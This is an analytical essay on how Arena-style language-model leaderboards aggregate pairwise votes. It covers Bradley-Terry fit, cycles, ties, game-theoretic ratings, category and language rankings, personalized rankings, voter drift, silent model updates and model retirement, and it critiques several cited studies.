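Adding an identical copy of C to the example increases B's lead over A from 26 points to 47, because B then has two opponents it beats easily. If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly true, the copy would make no difference in the long run. How much a rank depends on the pool of language models therefore depends on how badly Bradley-Terry fits the votes. A later section covers experiments that remove whole families of models.

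Xing offers one explanation of how such results might arise. In Xing's example, A is truly the best model, B is second and C is third, and most voters choose the better model in each comparison. The difference between B and C is easy to notice, but A's advantages take effort to find. The log-odds of a correct vote for A over B, A over C and B over C are in the ratio 1 to 1 to 5. The fit puts B first because an advantage that is hard to see affects the ratings in the same way as a small one. On Arena, A might be a model whose facts are more reliable, if few voters check them.

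### Do Arena's votes contain cycles?

In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026) checked which forms of transitivity hold in five sets of Arena votes and two from GenAI-Bench, a collection of votes on image and video generators. They needed to know which forms they could safely assume when looking for the best of several models at the lowest cost.

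| Votes | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | holds | holds | fails |
| Arena, search | holds | fails | fails |
| Arena, images as input | fails | fails | fails |
| Arena, image generation | fails | fails | fails |
| Arena, early text conversations | fails | fails | fails |
| GenAI-Bench, image generation | holds | fails | fails |
| GenAI-Bench, video generation | fails | fails | fails |

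Strong transitivity, which Bradley-Terry implies, failed everywhere. In the votes on models that take images as input, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat Gemini 2.0 Flash.

However, the violations with published win rates are small. Arena's image-generation votes cover eight models, labelled A to H. In the cycle, B beats D 52% of the time, D beats C 52% and C beats B 51%. No set of ratings can fit all three results, but one can come within about 12 rating points, or 1.7 percentage points, on each pair. The three models are nearly equal overall, with average win rates against the other seven of 53.7%, 53.0% and 52.9%. The strong form fails by a similar amount. A beats D 63% of the time and D beats C 52%, so A should beat C at least 63% of the time, but it does so 60% of the time.

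Chance alone can produce violations this small. Distinguishing a true win rate of 51% from an even split takes about 9,600 votes on that pair. Gharat and colleagues treat the observed win rates as exact, and for the early text conversations and the GenAI-Bench votes, they required only one vote per pair of models. The cycle they report in the early conversations, among three weak models (RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-snoozy), could easily be due to chance.

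In all seven datasets, though, one model beat every other model head to head. Voting theorists call such a model a Condorcet winner. The cycles were all among lower-ranked models, so "the best model" had a clear meaning in each dataset. But a Condorcet winner doesn't always get the highest rating. In the 52-55-70 example, A is a Condorcet winner, and Bradley-Terry ranks it second.

Xing tested whether the cycles in Arena's votes exceed what chance would produce, using the same 57,477 votes in which removing two was enough to change the leader. Xing dropped the ties (31% of the votes) and kept pairs with at least 100 remaining votes, which left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Xing then separated the part of the observed log-odds that ratings can explain from the cyclic part, which no ratings can explain.

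The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total variation. Some of that had to be noise, so Xing fitted the Bradley-Terry model, used it to simulate 2,000 sets of votes with no true cycles, and measured the cyclic part in each. It averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in only 5% of the simulations. A share of 4.2% or more would arise by chance about 8 times in 1,000.

With noise subtracted, the misfit is about 0.0013 bits per vote, which is how much worse the ratings predict votes than the true win rates would. This corresponds to a typical error of about 15 rating points for a pair of models, or 2 percentage points in its win rate. The ratings therefore describe these votes well. An error of that size hardly matters for two models 200 points apart, but it is larger than most of the gaps between neighbors at the top of the leaderboard. Because a rating averages over many opponents, the misfit usually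 affects it less than it affects the prediction for a single pair.

The finding is somewhat uncertain. No single loop of three models stood out once Xing allowed for the number of loops examined, so the evidence supports cycles in general rather than any particular one. Counting ties as half wins, as Arena's main method does, weakened the result to a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual threshold for significance. The test also can't show whether the cause is limited attention, differences between voters or a mixture of prompts.

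Failing to find cycles wouldn't prove that there are none either, since there might be too few votes to detect them. For this reason, Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, reverses the usual test. Toyoda's test assumes that weak transitivity fails, and concludes that it holds only if the votes are strong evidence against that assumption. The test needs clear majorities in the pairs it examines. For three models that beat each other in order 55% of the time, it takes about 420 votes per pair to have an even chance of confirming transitivity. At 51%, it takes more than 10,000. Arena has about 100 votes per possible pair, so the test generally can't confirm that closely matched models have a consistent order. Toyoda's theory also assumes that every pair has the same number of votes, which isn't true of Arena.

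### What does a tie mean?

Ties are a more common difficulty than cycles. Arena's half-and-half rule in effect treats a tie as evidence that the two models are equal. Suppose A wins 42 of 100 battles, B wins 28 and 30 are ties. Counting ties as half wins gives A a win rate of 57% and a lead of 49 points. Dropping them gives 60% and a lead of 70 points. If all pairs tied equally often, counting ties as half wins would mostly shrink the gaps between ratings without changing the order, but some pairs tie more often than others.

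Statisticians have had models for ties since the 1960s and 1970s. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, tried two of them on Arena's votes. In the Rao-Kupper model, a judge calls a tie when the difference between two answers is too small to notice, and an extra parameter sets that threshold. The Davidson model instead gives ties their own term. Writing π for e^β, it says

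P(tie) = ν√(π_A π_B) / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_A π_B))

where ν sets how common ties are overall. In both models, ties become less likely as the gap between the two strengths grows.

With one tie parameter for the whole leaderboard, both statistical models' errors on ties were above 10%. Ameli and colleagues then gave each language model its own tie parameters and added the contributions of the two models in a battle, so that the tendency to tie could vary from pair to pair. This reduced the errors in fitting ties by a factor of about 100 and improved the fit to wins and losses by a similar amount. Part of the improvement is unsurprising because the new version has many more parameters, but the result does show that the frequency of ties depends on which models are compared, not just on how far apart they are in strength.

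Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, argue that a tie is often better evidence about the prompt than about the models. If someone asks for the capital of France, a strong model and a weak one will both answer correctly, so a tie is no reason to bring their ratings closer together. They tested this on about 106,000 text battles, 24,000 search battles and 30,000 battles with images, of which 30% to 40% were ties.

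Their first experiment went through the battles in order, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating them. Skipping the updates for ties improved the predictions of all four rating systems they tried, even though the systems still had to predict ties. The average relative gain was 3.0% for Elo and 1.1% for an online version of Bradley-Terry. On the search data, Bradley-Terry's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping updates for the same number of randomly chosen battles made no difference, so the gain came from leaving out ties. The gain is small, and Arena fits all its votes at once instead of updating after each battle.

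For their second experiment, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the prompts of 3,000 text battles for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings had almost no effect, except that ties were 4% to 11% less likely in the tenth of battles with the widest gaps.

The last result is weaker evidence than it seems. If evenly matched models tie 30% of the time, Davidson's formula predicts ties in 29% of battles at a gap of 100 points and 27% at 200 points. So even if ties do depend on how closely two models are matched, the tie rate would hardly change over most of the leaderboard. The results for easy and objective prompts support the argument better, and they suggest that the meaning of a tie depends on the prompt, which a rating model should take into account.

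### What could replace a single number?

A full table of win rates would show every pairwise result, but it would be far too long to read and many entries would be empty. The alternatives use more numbers than one rating per model but fewer than the full table.

The most familiar alternative is a separate rating for each kind of prompt or voter, as in Arena's category leaderboards. If a cycle comes from mixing coding with fiction, splitting the votes removes it, and each rating remains easy to read. But each rating then uses fewer votes, so its margin of error is wider, and readers must decide how much each category matters to them. When the groups are unknown, researchers can try to infer them from the votes with a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, one for each group, but Fang and colleagues note that such mixtures are very hard to analyze.

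Ameli and colleagues keep one strength per model and add a measure of how closely the models' performances are related. When two models' performances rise and fall together, the same gap in strength produces a more lopsided result. The added measure can explain the 52-55-70 example with A in first place, if B and C are closely related and A is less like either. It can't explain a cycle, because the stronger model of any pair still wins more often. The relationships are hard to interpret directly, since many sets of them fit the votes equally well.

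Cycles need more than one coordinate. Liu, Chen and Yan (2026), in *Close and Sort*, work with models in which each competitor has two numbers, x and y, and the log-odds that A beats B are

x_A y_B − y_A x_B

If y is 1 for everyone, this becomes x_A − x_B, which is the Bradley-Terry model. With other values, it can describe a cycle. For example, placing A, B and C at equal angles around a circle of radius 0.68 reproduces the 60% cycle. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) develops a more general framework of this kind that allows more numbers per competitor.

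In a test on 3,600 small sets of comparisons, each covering seven language models and five questions, two numbers per model captured 89.2% of the variation in the log-odds. AI judges made these comparisons, so human votes may behave differently. Two numbers are also much harder to interpret than a single rating, because neither measures quality. A reader can use them to predict how a model should do against another model, but not to tell whether it is good.

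Liu, Chen and Yan also give a fast way to turn the two numbers into the single order that best agrees with the predicted win rates. Where the AI judges' preferences contained a cycle, this order fell short of the best possible one by 44% less than the Borda count's order did. But any order must still contradict at least one majority in a cycle. In the 60% example, the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B are equally good, so choosing one is arbitrary.

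*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) keeps a score for each competitor and estimates the cyclic part separately. This is probably the easiest addition to explain on a public leaderboard, which could keep its ratings and show a warning beside any pair whose results the ratings fit poorly.

A different kind of rating, based on game theory, doesn't change when someone adds copies of a model. Imagine two players who each choose a model, possibly at random, and whose payoff is how often their model wins. At an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing their choice alone. Nash averaging, a method that *Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes and extends, rates each model by how it does against the equilibrium choices. In the 52-55-70 example, both players always choose A, so each model's score is its win rate against A,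 which is 50% for A itself, 48% for B and 45% for C. The order is A, B, C, and removing or copying C doesn't change the order of A and B. B's 70% win rate against C has no effect on the scores.

*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) added a third player, who chooses the prompt. One player picks a model to defend, another picks a challenger, and the third scores higher when the prompt clearly separates the two models. A model's rating is how much the defending player would gain or lose by switching to it at equilibrium, so a model rates highly if it performs well against strong challengers on prompts that separate them clearly.

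They compared this with Elo ratings for 17 models on 500 difficult prompts drawn from Arena. Without extra prompts, the two rankings were similar, with a few models moving by one or two places. They then added copies of prompts on which the top model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly. Its Elo rank had fallen substantially after 250 additions, but its equilibrium rating kept it in first place even after 500. The relevant result is this stability. The first place itself means little, because the judge was also Gemini 1.5 Pro and AI judges can favor their own answers.

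Equilibrium ratings are harder to explain and to compute than Arena's. The method needs a result for every pair of models on every prompt, but an Arena battle sends a user's prompt to only two models, so an AI judge would have to supply most of the comparisons. A game can also have many equilibria. The researchers found 128 in this one and needed another rule to choose between them. Three models tied for first place under one kind of equilibrium but not under another.

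A small group of prompts that separate the best models largely determines equilibrium ratings. This protects the ratings against someone who floods the site with one question, but it discards information about what people usually ask. If a thousand users need help with the same kind of email, a Borda count gives their votes a thousand times the weight of one unusual request, while an equilibrium rating can count the repeated prompt only once.

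## Whose prompts and whose preferences does the ranking average?

An overall rating weights each kind of prompt by its share of the votes. Those shares depend on who visits Arena and what they need. If the shares change, two models can swap places in the ranking even though neither has changed.

Suppose voters prefer model A to model B in 70% of battles on coding prompts but only 40% of battles on writing prompts, and nobody asks for anything else. If coding makes up a share c of the prompts, A's overall win rate is

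0.7c + 0.4(1 − c) = 0.4 + 0.3c

This is above one half only when c is more than a third.

| Coding share | A's win rate | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | −70 |
| 20% | 46% | −28 |
| 33.3% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 55% | 35 |
| 80% | 64% | 100 |
| 100% | 70% | 147 |

A programmer who trusted a leaderboard where 20% of the prompts are about coding would choose B and get the worse answer to 70% of coding questions. Collecting more votes wouldn't help, because it would only make the estimate of the same average more precise. Mixing prompts can also produce the cycles described earlier, and *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) shows that someone who deliberately adds prompts in one language can raise a model by up to 15 places.

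### Who votes, and what do they ask?

Arena's voters are whoever comes to the site and chooses to vote. The French government runs a similar site, which has published its own Bradley-Terry ranking since November 2025. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about that site, warns that the prompts, the user population and self-selection influence the votes, and calls the ranking indicative rather than definitive. The same caution applies to Arena.

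As of November 22, 2026, a third of the votes on Arena's text leaderboard (3,086,586 of 9,241,799) came from prompts that Arena classes under software and IT services. That share happens to be almost exactly the tipping point in the example. Creative writing accounted for 16% of the votes and prompts in Russian for 11%. These groups can overlap, since people also ask for code in Russian.

The shares depend partly on how Arena defines its categories. A separate coding leaderboard had 1,153,094 votes in mid-May 2026, according to Arena. That is well under half the November figure for software and IT, and six months of new votes probably don't explain the whole difference.

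Languages are very unevenly represented. The French leaderboard of December 2025 had 52,096 votes across 178 models. Even if the French vote count has tripled since, Russian prompts influence the overall ratings more than six times as much as French ones. Specialist prompts are also fairly scarce. Arena's leaderboard for expert-level prompts had 209,178 votes in early November 2025, and its medical leaderboard had 241,145 in late December.

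Much less is public about the voters, since Arena's 2025 release doesn't identify them. A 2023 release did distinguish users. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) found that only 115 of the 13,383 users in that release had taken part in at least 25 battles. Those 115, fewer than 1% of users, wrote about 6,800 prompts in total.

### How different are the category rankings?

Arena publishes separate rankings for many tasks, professions and languages. These are some models' ranks on four of its leaderboards on November 22, 2026:

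| Model | Overall | Software and IT | Creative writing | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Muse Wonder (Max) | 4 | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 5 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 8 | below 15 | 1 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 10 | 5 | 11 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 132 | 61 | 80 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 96 | 135 | 71 | 90 |
| GPT-5 (High) | 113 | 144 | 163 | 113 |
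| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 204 | 207 | 165 | 186 |

The overall and category rankings broadly agree. The top tens for software, creative writing and Russian each include eight of the overall top ten. The order within the top ten changes much more. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first for creative writing but eighth overall and outside the top 15 for software.

Muse Wonder and Claude Opus 5.5 show a pattern similar to that of models A and B in the example, but with smaller gaps. Muse Wonder is 11 points ahead on software prompts, so it should win about 52% of the time. On Arena's creative-writing leaderboard, it is 30 points behind and should win about 46% of the time. Its overall lead of 5 points doesn't help a novelist choose between the two models, and it helps a programmer only a little.

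Some of these rank changes are probably noise. A new model with 4,000 votes would have only about 650 on creative writing, giving it a margin of error of roughly 27 points. For two such models, the margin on the gap would be about 38 points, so a 30-point gap would be inconclusive. Rank changes among older models are better evidence because those models have usually received more votes. GPT-5 does worse in both software and creative writing than overall, so its overall rank probably depends heavily on other kinds of prompts.

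Rankings in narrow categories are even noisier, as on the French leaderboard. In late 2025, the leader on Arena's medical leaderboard had 1,030 votes and a margin of 20 points, and its true rank could have been anywhere from 1 to 9. Someone choosing a model for a hospital would care more about the medical ranking than the overall one, but the medical ranking is much less certain.

### Does each language need its own ranking?

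Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, argue that the overall ranking fails because it mixes groups of voters with coherent but conflicting preferences, which differ mainly by language. They used 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties that Arena released in 2025, covering 52 models and 116 languages. They fitted one global Bradley-Terry ranking to all the votes, then 388 more, one for each group of at least 50 votes that shared a language, a language family, a task, or a combination of these.

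The group rankings differed greatly from the global one. Across language families, the global top five models were on average 5 to 14 places away from their global ranks. Grok 4, third in the global ranking, came last of the 52 models in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hausa. The language rankings also spread the models' ratings much further apart and gave the actual winners higher probabilities than the global ranking did.

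Moondra and colleagues then looked for a small set of rankings that would fit most votes. In their terms, a ranking "covers" a vote if it gave the winner at least a set probability of winning, such as 65%. Five group rankings together covered more than 96% of the decisive votes, while the global ranking covered 21%.

If language divides voters this sharply, the overall ranking is close to useless, but most of these results would look similar even if all voters had the same preferences.

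The finding that about 72% of decisive votes cancel out, because someone else voted the opposite way on the same two models, doesn't necessarily mean that voters disagree deeply. (The abstract puts the share at nearly two thirds.) If A beats B in 64 of 100 battles, which is a clear lead by Arena's standards, B's 36 wins cancel 36 of A's, so 72 of the 100 votes cancel. In general, if the stronger model's win rate is p, a share of 2(1 − p) of the votes will cancel. This happens even when every voter has the same chance of preferring A, because A gives the better answer to some prompts and B to others.

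The global ranking's low coverage is no better as evidence. It gave the winner a probability of at least 70% in only about 11% of votes. A 70% prediction requires a gap of at least 147 points, and many models paired on Arena are closer than that, partly because Arena has favored close matches. If A beats B 60% of the time, a ranking that predicts 60% is correct but covers none of their battles at this threshold.

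The paper also understates what a rating gap means. It converts a 50-point gap into a 53% win rate and calls the top 50 models statistically indistinguishable. On the standard scale, a 50-point gap means a 57% win rate. The paper's conversion uses powers of e, whereas Arena's scale uses powers of 10, and it conflicts with the paper's own results. The global ratings run from 867 to 1,144, a gap that the paper's conversion would turn into a win rate of only 67%. No vote could have reached the 70% threshold under that conversion, but about 11% did. A 57% win rate can also be distinguished from an even split, since about 200 battles between the two models reduce the margin of error to 7 percentage points.

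Small group size probably explains much of the spread in the language rankings. Fifty votes among 52 models give each model about two battles, and a rating based on two battles has a standard error of roughly 245 points. A model that wins both gets a very high rating and one that loses both gets a very low one, whatever the voters' tastes. Moondra and colleagues compared the language groups with random groups of votes, whose ratings were much closer together. The comparison would be convincing if the random groups were as small as the language groups, but the paper doesn't give their sizes.

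The other groups fit this simpler explanation. Task groups combine votes from all languages, so they are large, and their rankings looked much like the global one. Groups that combined a language with a task, which are smaller still, had wide spreads, as the language groups did. Grok 4's last place in the Afro-Asiatic family may have the same cause. The model came out in July 2025, late in the period the data cover, so it probably had few votes in those languages.

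A ranking fitted to a small group's votes also looks more accurate than it is when researchers test it on those same votes, as Moondra and colleagues did. With 50 votes and 51 free strengths, a Bradley-Terry fit can reproduce almost every vote and still fail to predict new ones. A fairer test would fit each language's ranking to half of its votes, then check whether it predicted the other half better than the global ranking did.

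The 96% figure is even less informative, because a vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings fits it, and nobody has to say beforehand which one. If the 52 models were put in five random orders, with wide gaps between neighbors, each order would have an even chance of fitting any given vote. All five would miss only one vote in 32, so together they would cover about 97%. Two rankings would cover every vote if one were the reverse of the other. At the 65% threshold, the method picked the rankings for Thai prompts, Dutch prompts involving creativity, Japanese math, Arabic coding and Romanian prompts needing domain knowledge. These seem unlikely to be the five main schools of opinion among Arena's voters.

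Language may still matter a good deal. Arena's Russian leaderboard has about a million votes, enough for much steadier ratings, and its ranking differs moderately from the overall one. Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, is sixth in Russian but outside the overall top 15. The differences could be larger in languages where developers have less text to train on, but those languages are also likely to have the fewest votes.

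### Does each person have a different ranking?

Gârbacea and colleagues made a separate ranking for each of the 115 active users in the 2023 data, using only that person's votes. They measured how closely each personal ranking matched the global one, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With Bradley-Terry ratings, the average correlation was 0.04, and 57% of users were below 0.1. With Elo ratings, the average was 0.43. They conclude that global rankings fail to capture most users' preferences and are "actively misleading" as a guide to choosing a model.

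However, these users wrote an average of only 59 prompts each, and the data covered 20 models. That is about six battles per model, for a standard error of roughly 142 points on each personal rating. Suppose, for illustration, that the models' true ratings have a standard deviation of 100 points and that all users agree on them completely. Errors this large would still bring the expected correlation down to about

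100 / √(100² + 142²) = 0.58

On this assumption, an observed correlation of 0.43 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.43/0.58, or 0.75. That allows for real differences between people, but it also means that most users broadly share the global order. The calculation is rough, and a different spread of true ratings would change the result.

The much lower Bradley-Terry figure needs a different explanation, since it comes from the same people and votes. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley-Terry is more sensitive to individual taste, while Elo smooths each person's ratings toward the aggregate. But each personal Elo calculation starts all the models at 1,000 and uses only that person's votes, so it can't pull the ratings toward the global order. If a user's votes were unrelated to the global order, their Elo correlation should also be near zero.

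The Bradley-Terry fit is a more likely cause. With six battles each, some models win or lose every one, which makes their best-fitting strength infinite. Software has to impose a cutoff, and the resulting order can depend more on that cutoff than on the votes. The 0.04 is therefore weak evidence of disagreement between people.

A direct way to check whether people have stable rankings of their own would be to split each person's votes in half and make a ranking from each half. A person would have a stable ranking if the two agreed with each other more than either agreed with rankings made from equally small samples of other people's votes. The paper's main text doesn't report such a check.

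It does report a different test, in which the researchers predicted each user's ratings from the topics and writing style of their prompts. For 18 users kept out of training, the predictions had 35% less error than the average user's ratings under Elo, and 12% less under Bradley-Terry. This suggests that some of the differences between people are real. But the researchers chose the design of their predictors based on its performance on those same 18 users, so the improvement is probably smaller than it looks.

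Even if each person's ranking of the models were stable, differences between those rankings wouldn't show that people have different tastes. Two people who would choose the same answers to the same questions may still prefer different models because one mostly asks about history and the other mostly asks for code.

### What could replace the average?

Tailoring a leaderboard to people's prompts can make it more useful to them if they differ mainly in what they ask. Accounting for differences in what they like also requires information about the people themselves.

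Arena's category leaderboards are the easiest for readers to use, because readers only have to know which category their work belongs to. They work well for someone whose one main use matches a large category, but less well for a French doctor, who would want a leaderboard for medical prompts in French, where many models would have only a handful of votes.

For people with several uses, the votes can be reweighted to a stated prompt mix. If a category makes up a share s of the votes and a share q of the reader's own prompts, each vote in it gets a weight of

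w = q / s

Suppose half the votes in the earlier example came from coding, but the reader's own use is 20% coding and 80% writing. Each coding vote gets a weight of 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, and each writing vote gets 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. For this reader, A's 35-point lead becomes a 28-point deficit. Pollsters use the same method when their sample has too many people from one group, such as older people.

Unequal weights make the ratings less certain. In this case, 1,000 reweighted votes give about as much precision as 735 ordinary ones, and the loss grows as the reader's mix differs more from Arena's. Reweighting also assumes that the votes within each category suit the reader. If Arena's coding prompts are mostly short exercises and the reader maintains a large old program, changing the weight on the coding category won't correct for that.

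A reader can get a rough version of this from the published leaderboards by averaging the rating gaps. Muse Wonder leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 11 points on software and trails it by 30 on creative writing. For someone who splits their time evenly between the two, Opus 5.5 comes out about 10 points ahead. Muse Wonder would lead only if software made up more than 73% of the mix. (The margins of error carry over, so neither result is certain.)

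Categories are a coarse way to describe a prompt. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead trained a language model to predict each model's Bradley-Terry strength from the prompt itself. The formula for win rates stays the same, but each strength β becomes a function of the prompt, so the ranking can change from one prompt to another. The system can also produce a leaderboard for a set of prompts, so a company could enter its past requests and get a ranking for its own work.

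Frick and colleagues used the predictions to build a router, which picks a model to answer each prompt. It took first place on Arena in January 2025, which is good evidence that the best model varies predictably from prompt to prompt. The method needs a sample of the user's prompts but nothing else about the user. If two people would choose different answers to the same prompt, the basic version still averages their preferences. It also needs votes on a model to learn where that model is strong, so it can't predict much about a new model.

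Moondra and colleagues propose small sets of rankings, which would give readers a choice between a few averages. A reader has to know which ranking applies before seeing the answers, whereas the 96% figure allows the ranking to be chosen after the vote. The obvious way to choose is by language or task, but the researchers would need to show that a ranking chosen this way predicts new votes better than the global one.

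They also propose showing a user answers from a small set of models and letting the user pick, which requires no knowledge of the user but costs more for every prompt. By the paper's estimate, six models chosen for variety would satisfy 39% to 61% of votes, depending on the selection method, compared with 21% for the six highest-ranked models. These estimates rely on the same group rankings, including those based on as few as 50 votes, so the real advantage could be much smaller. The idea is still reasonable, since the six highest-ranked models may all be good at the same things.

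## Do ratings stay comparable as models and voters change?

Arena's text leaderboard puts models from 2023 and 2026 on one scale, although different people judged them on different prompts. The Bradley-Terry fit does not use the date of each vote. This is harmless if models, voters and prompts stay the same while the votes come in, an assumption called stationarity. In practice all three change, and so does the model pool.

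### When a model changes behind its name

Companies can update a model without renaming it. A rating fitted to all past votes then estimates the average strength of the versions, weighted by how many votes each received. The Elo system gives recent votes more weight, so its rating moves toward the newest version's strength.

Suppose a model plays 500 battles against opponents with settled ratings of 1,000 and wins half of them. Its developer then improves it, and it wins 64% from then on, as a model rated 1,100 would. With K = 4, the two methods would on average report these ratings:

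| Battles since the update | True strength | Elo system | Bradley-Terry on all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 120 | 1,100 | 1,049 | 1,019 |
| 500 | 1,100 | 1,093 | 1,049 |
| 2,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,079 |

After 500 battles, Elo has nearly reached the new version's level, while Bradley-Terry is halfway between the old and new versions. But with this K, an Elo rating is too noisy for a reader to tell a modest update from luck. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) reports that players' skill changes in real games too, and rejects the Bradley-Terry model on all eight sets of game results it examines.

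Listing the improved version as a separate model avoids the problem. After 500 battles, it would have a rating of about 1,100 with a margin of 32 points, and the old version would keep its 1,000. When LMSYS listed two versions of GPT-4 separately in 2023, the March version was rated 1,201 and the June version 1,152. The March version was only in Arena until June, so the gap could have come from a change in voters or opponents. LMSYS brought it back and collected about 1,000 new votes, and it still did well. Two versions of GPT-3.5 from the same months were only 6 points apart, which is also evidence against a general change in the voters.

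Separate listings work only if Arena knows that a model has been updated. Some model names are meant to refer to changing versions, and Willison (2025) warned that OpenAI's "chatgpt-4o-latest" tended to change without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 online services that give software access to language models. Every hour for more than four months, it recorded the probabilities each model gave to its next token (a word or part of a word) to detect shifts. It found 37 suspected changes on 29 services. Thirty-four of the changes involved models with published weights, so the hosting company had presumably changed how it ran the model. Voters might not notice many of these changes, but *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that any unannounced change weakens the link between a published evaluation and the system people use.

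Claude Fable 5 changed more visibly. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that at its launch in June 2026 the model passed some prompts to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and that testers couldn't readily tell which model they were getting. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on June 12 because of US export controls and restored it on July 1, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the returning version scored about 10 percentage points lower on Mercor's own test of software work, and attributes the drop mainly to a new safety filter that sent more prompts to Opus 4.8.

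On July 12, Arena removed votes cast before July 1 from Fable 5's ratings for code, images, documents and search. The changelog entry doesn't mention the text leaderboard, where Fable 5 ranked sixth in November, so that rating may still combine both versions. The effect on ordinary chat could be small, since Mercor found almost no change on professional tasks outside software. Arena's policy is to remove a model if the released version differs from the one Arena rated before release, but it has no similar rule for updates after release.

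### When voters become harder to please

When the crowd changes, a rating fitted to all past votes averages the preferences of old and new voters. Only people who voted while both models in a pair were available could compare them. The rating of a model removed in 2023 therefore depends on what voters wanted in 2023.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, measured how Arena's voters changed between May 2023 and August 2024. They compared votes on the same pairs of models over time, using 1.26 million votes on models with fixed versions. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, the share went from 15.5% to 23.3%, rising in every pair.

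Harder prompts explain little of the rise that Chen and colleagues could measure. Accounting for the prompts' language, subject, difficulty and length reduced it only to 1.57 points a month, and on easy English prompts it was 1.30. Changes in who voted don't explain it either. Votes from the same network address became harsher by 1.90 points a month, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. The overall share of "both are bad" votes hardly changed, from 19.4% in the first month to 20.6% in the last, so people seem to have raised their standards about as fast as the models improved.

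The order of the models was much steadier. When voters did choose a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start. (Its share had fallen in 2023, but there were few votes then.)

However, rising standards can narrow the gaps between ratings, because Arena counts a "both bad" vote as half a win for each model. Suppose the stronger model wins two thirds of the votes that choose a winner. It leads by 83 points if 70% of all votes choose a winner, but by only 66 points if 56% do, even though nobody's preference between the two models has changed. The drop from 70% to 56% is about the size of the change that Chen and colleagues found over 2024. On votes from converted chat sessions, which include only clear choices, the stronger model would lead by 120 points.

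This is the best available study of drift in Arena's votes, but it doesn't fully separate a change in voters from a change in prompts. The data contain no prompt text, so people may have asked harder questions in ways that the labels missed. Several people can also share a network address. The data end in August 2024.

The study also provides little evidence about changes in taste. If voters began to prefer shorter answers, the stronger model would gain votes in some pairs and lose them in others, and its overall share could stay the same. Such a shift would affect the order of the models more than a general rise in standards would, but no published study appears to isolate it well.

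### When prompts change and models retire

A rating averages over past prompts, which may differ from what people ask now. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that the share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and fell to 6.2% by January 2025.

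Arena retires some models by no longer showing them in battles, but it still counts their old votes, so models don't all face the same changing mix. The critique found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing by the spring of 2025, while Arena's public code listed only 47 as retired. The share that had almost stopped appearing was 80% for proprietary models and 88% to 89% for models with open weights or fully open code.

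To test the consequences, the critics simulated four models, A to D, on two tasks. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. The first 1,000 battles mostly used the first task, and the next 1,000 gradually shifted to the second. When all four models stayed in, the Bradley-Terry fit gave the order the critics treated as correct. When D left after the first 1,000 battles, the final order was completely different, with A and D too low and B and C too high. D had missed most of the battles on the task where it did well against B, and its old results still influenced the other models' ratings.

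The simulation shows that retirement can reorder models, but its numbers are extreme. B's results against D change by the equivalent of about 620 points, while the gap between Muse Wonder and Claude Opus 5.5 differs by 41 points between software and creative writing. The "correct" order is also an average over both periods, so someone who only cares about today's tasks would want an order based on the second period.

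Arena's weighting doesn't solve this problem, because it corrects for how often each pair of models appeared but not for when. A pair with a few hundred votes from 2023 can count as much as one with thousands from 2026, so weighting can give old prompts and old voters more influence than they would have without it.

### Why the comparisons must connect

Retiring models could also break the chain of comparisons between old and new ones. Suppose voters compared A only with B in 2023, and C only with D in 2026. Adding 500 points to the ratings of both C and D wouldn't change the predicted result of any battle in the data, so we can't tell from the votes whether C is better than A.

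A single link isn't enough if the results all go one way. If C beat A in every one of their battles, the fit could always improve by moving C and D further up, and the best gap would be infinite. For a unique set of finite ratings, however one divides the models into two groups, each group must have at least one win against the other. (Ties also count.)

Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee a precise result. If the only link between 2023 and 2026 were 100 votes on two evenly matched models, the margin of error on the gap between the two periods would be about 68 points, no matter how many other votes each period had.

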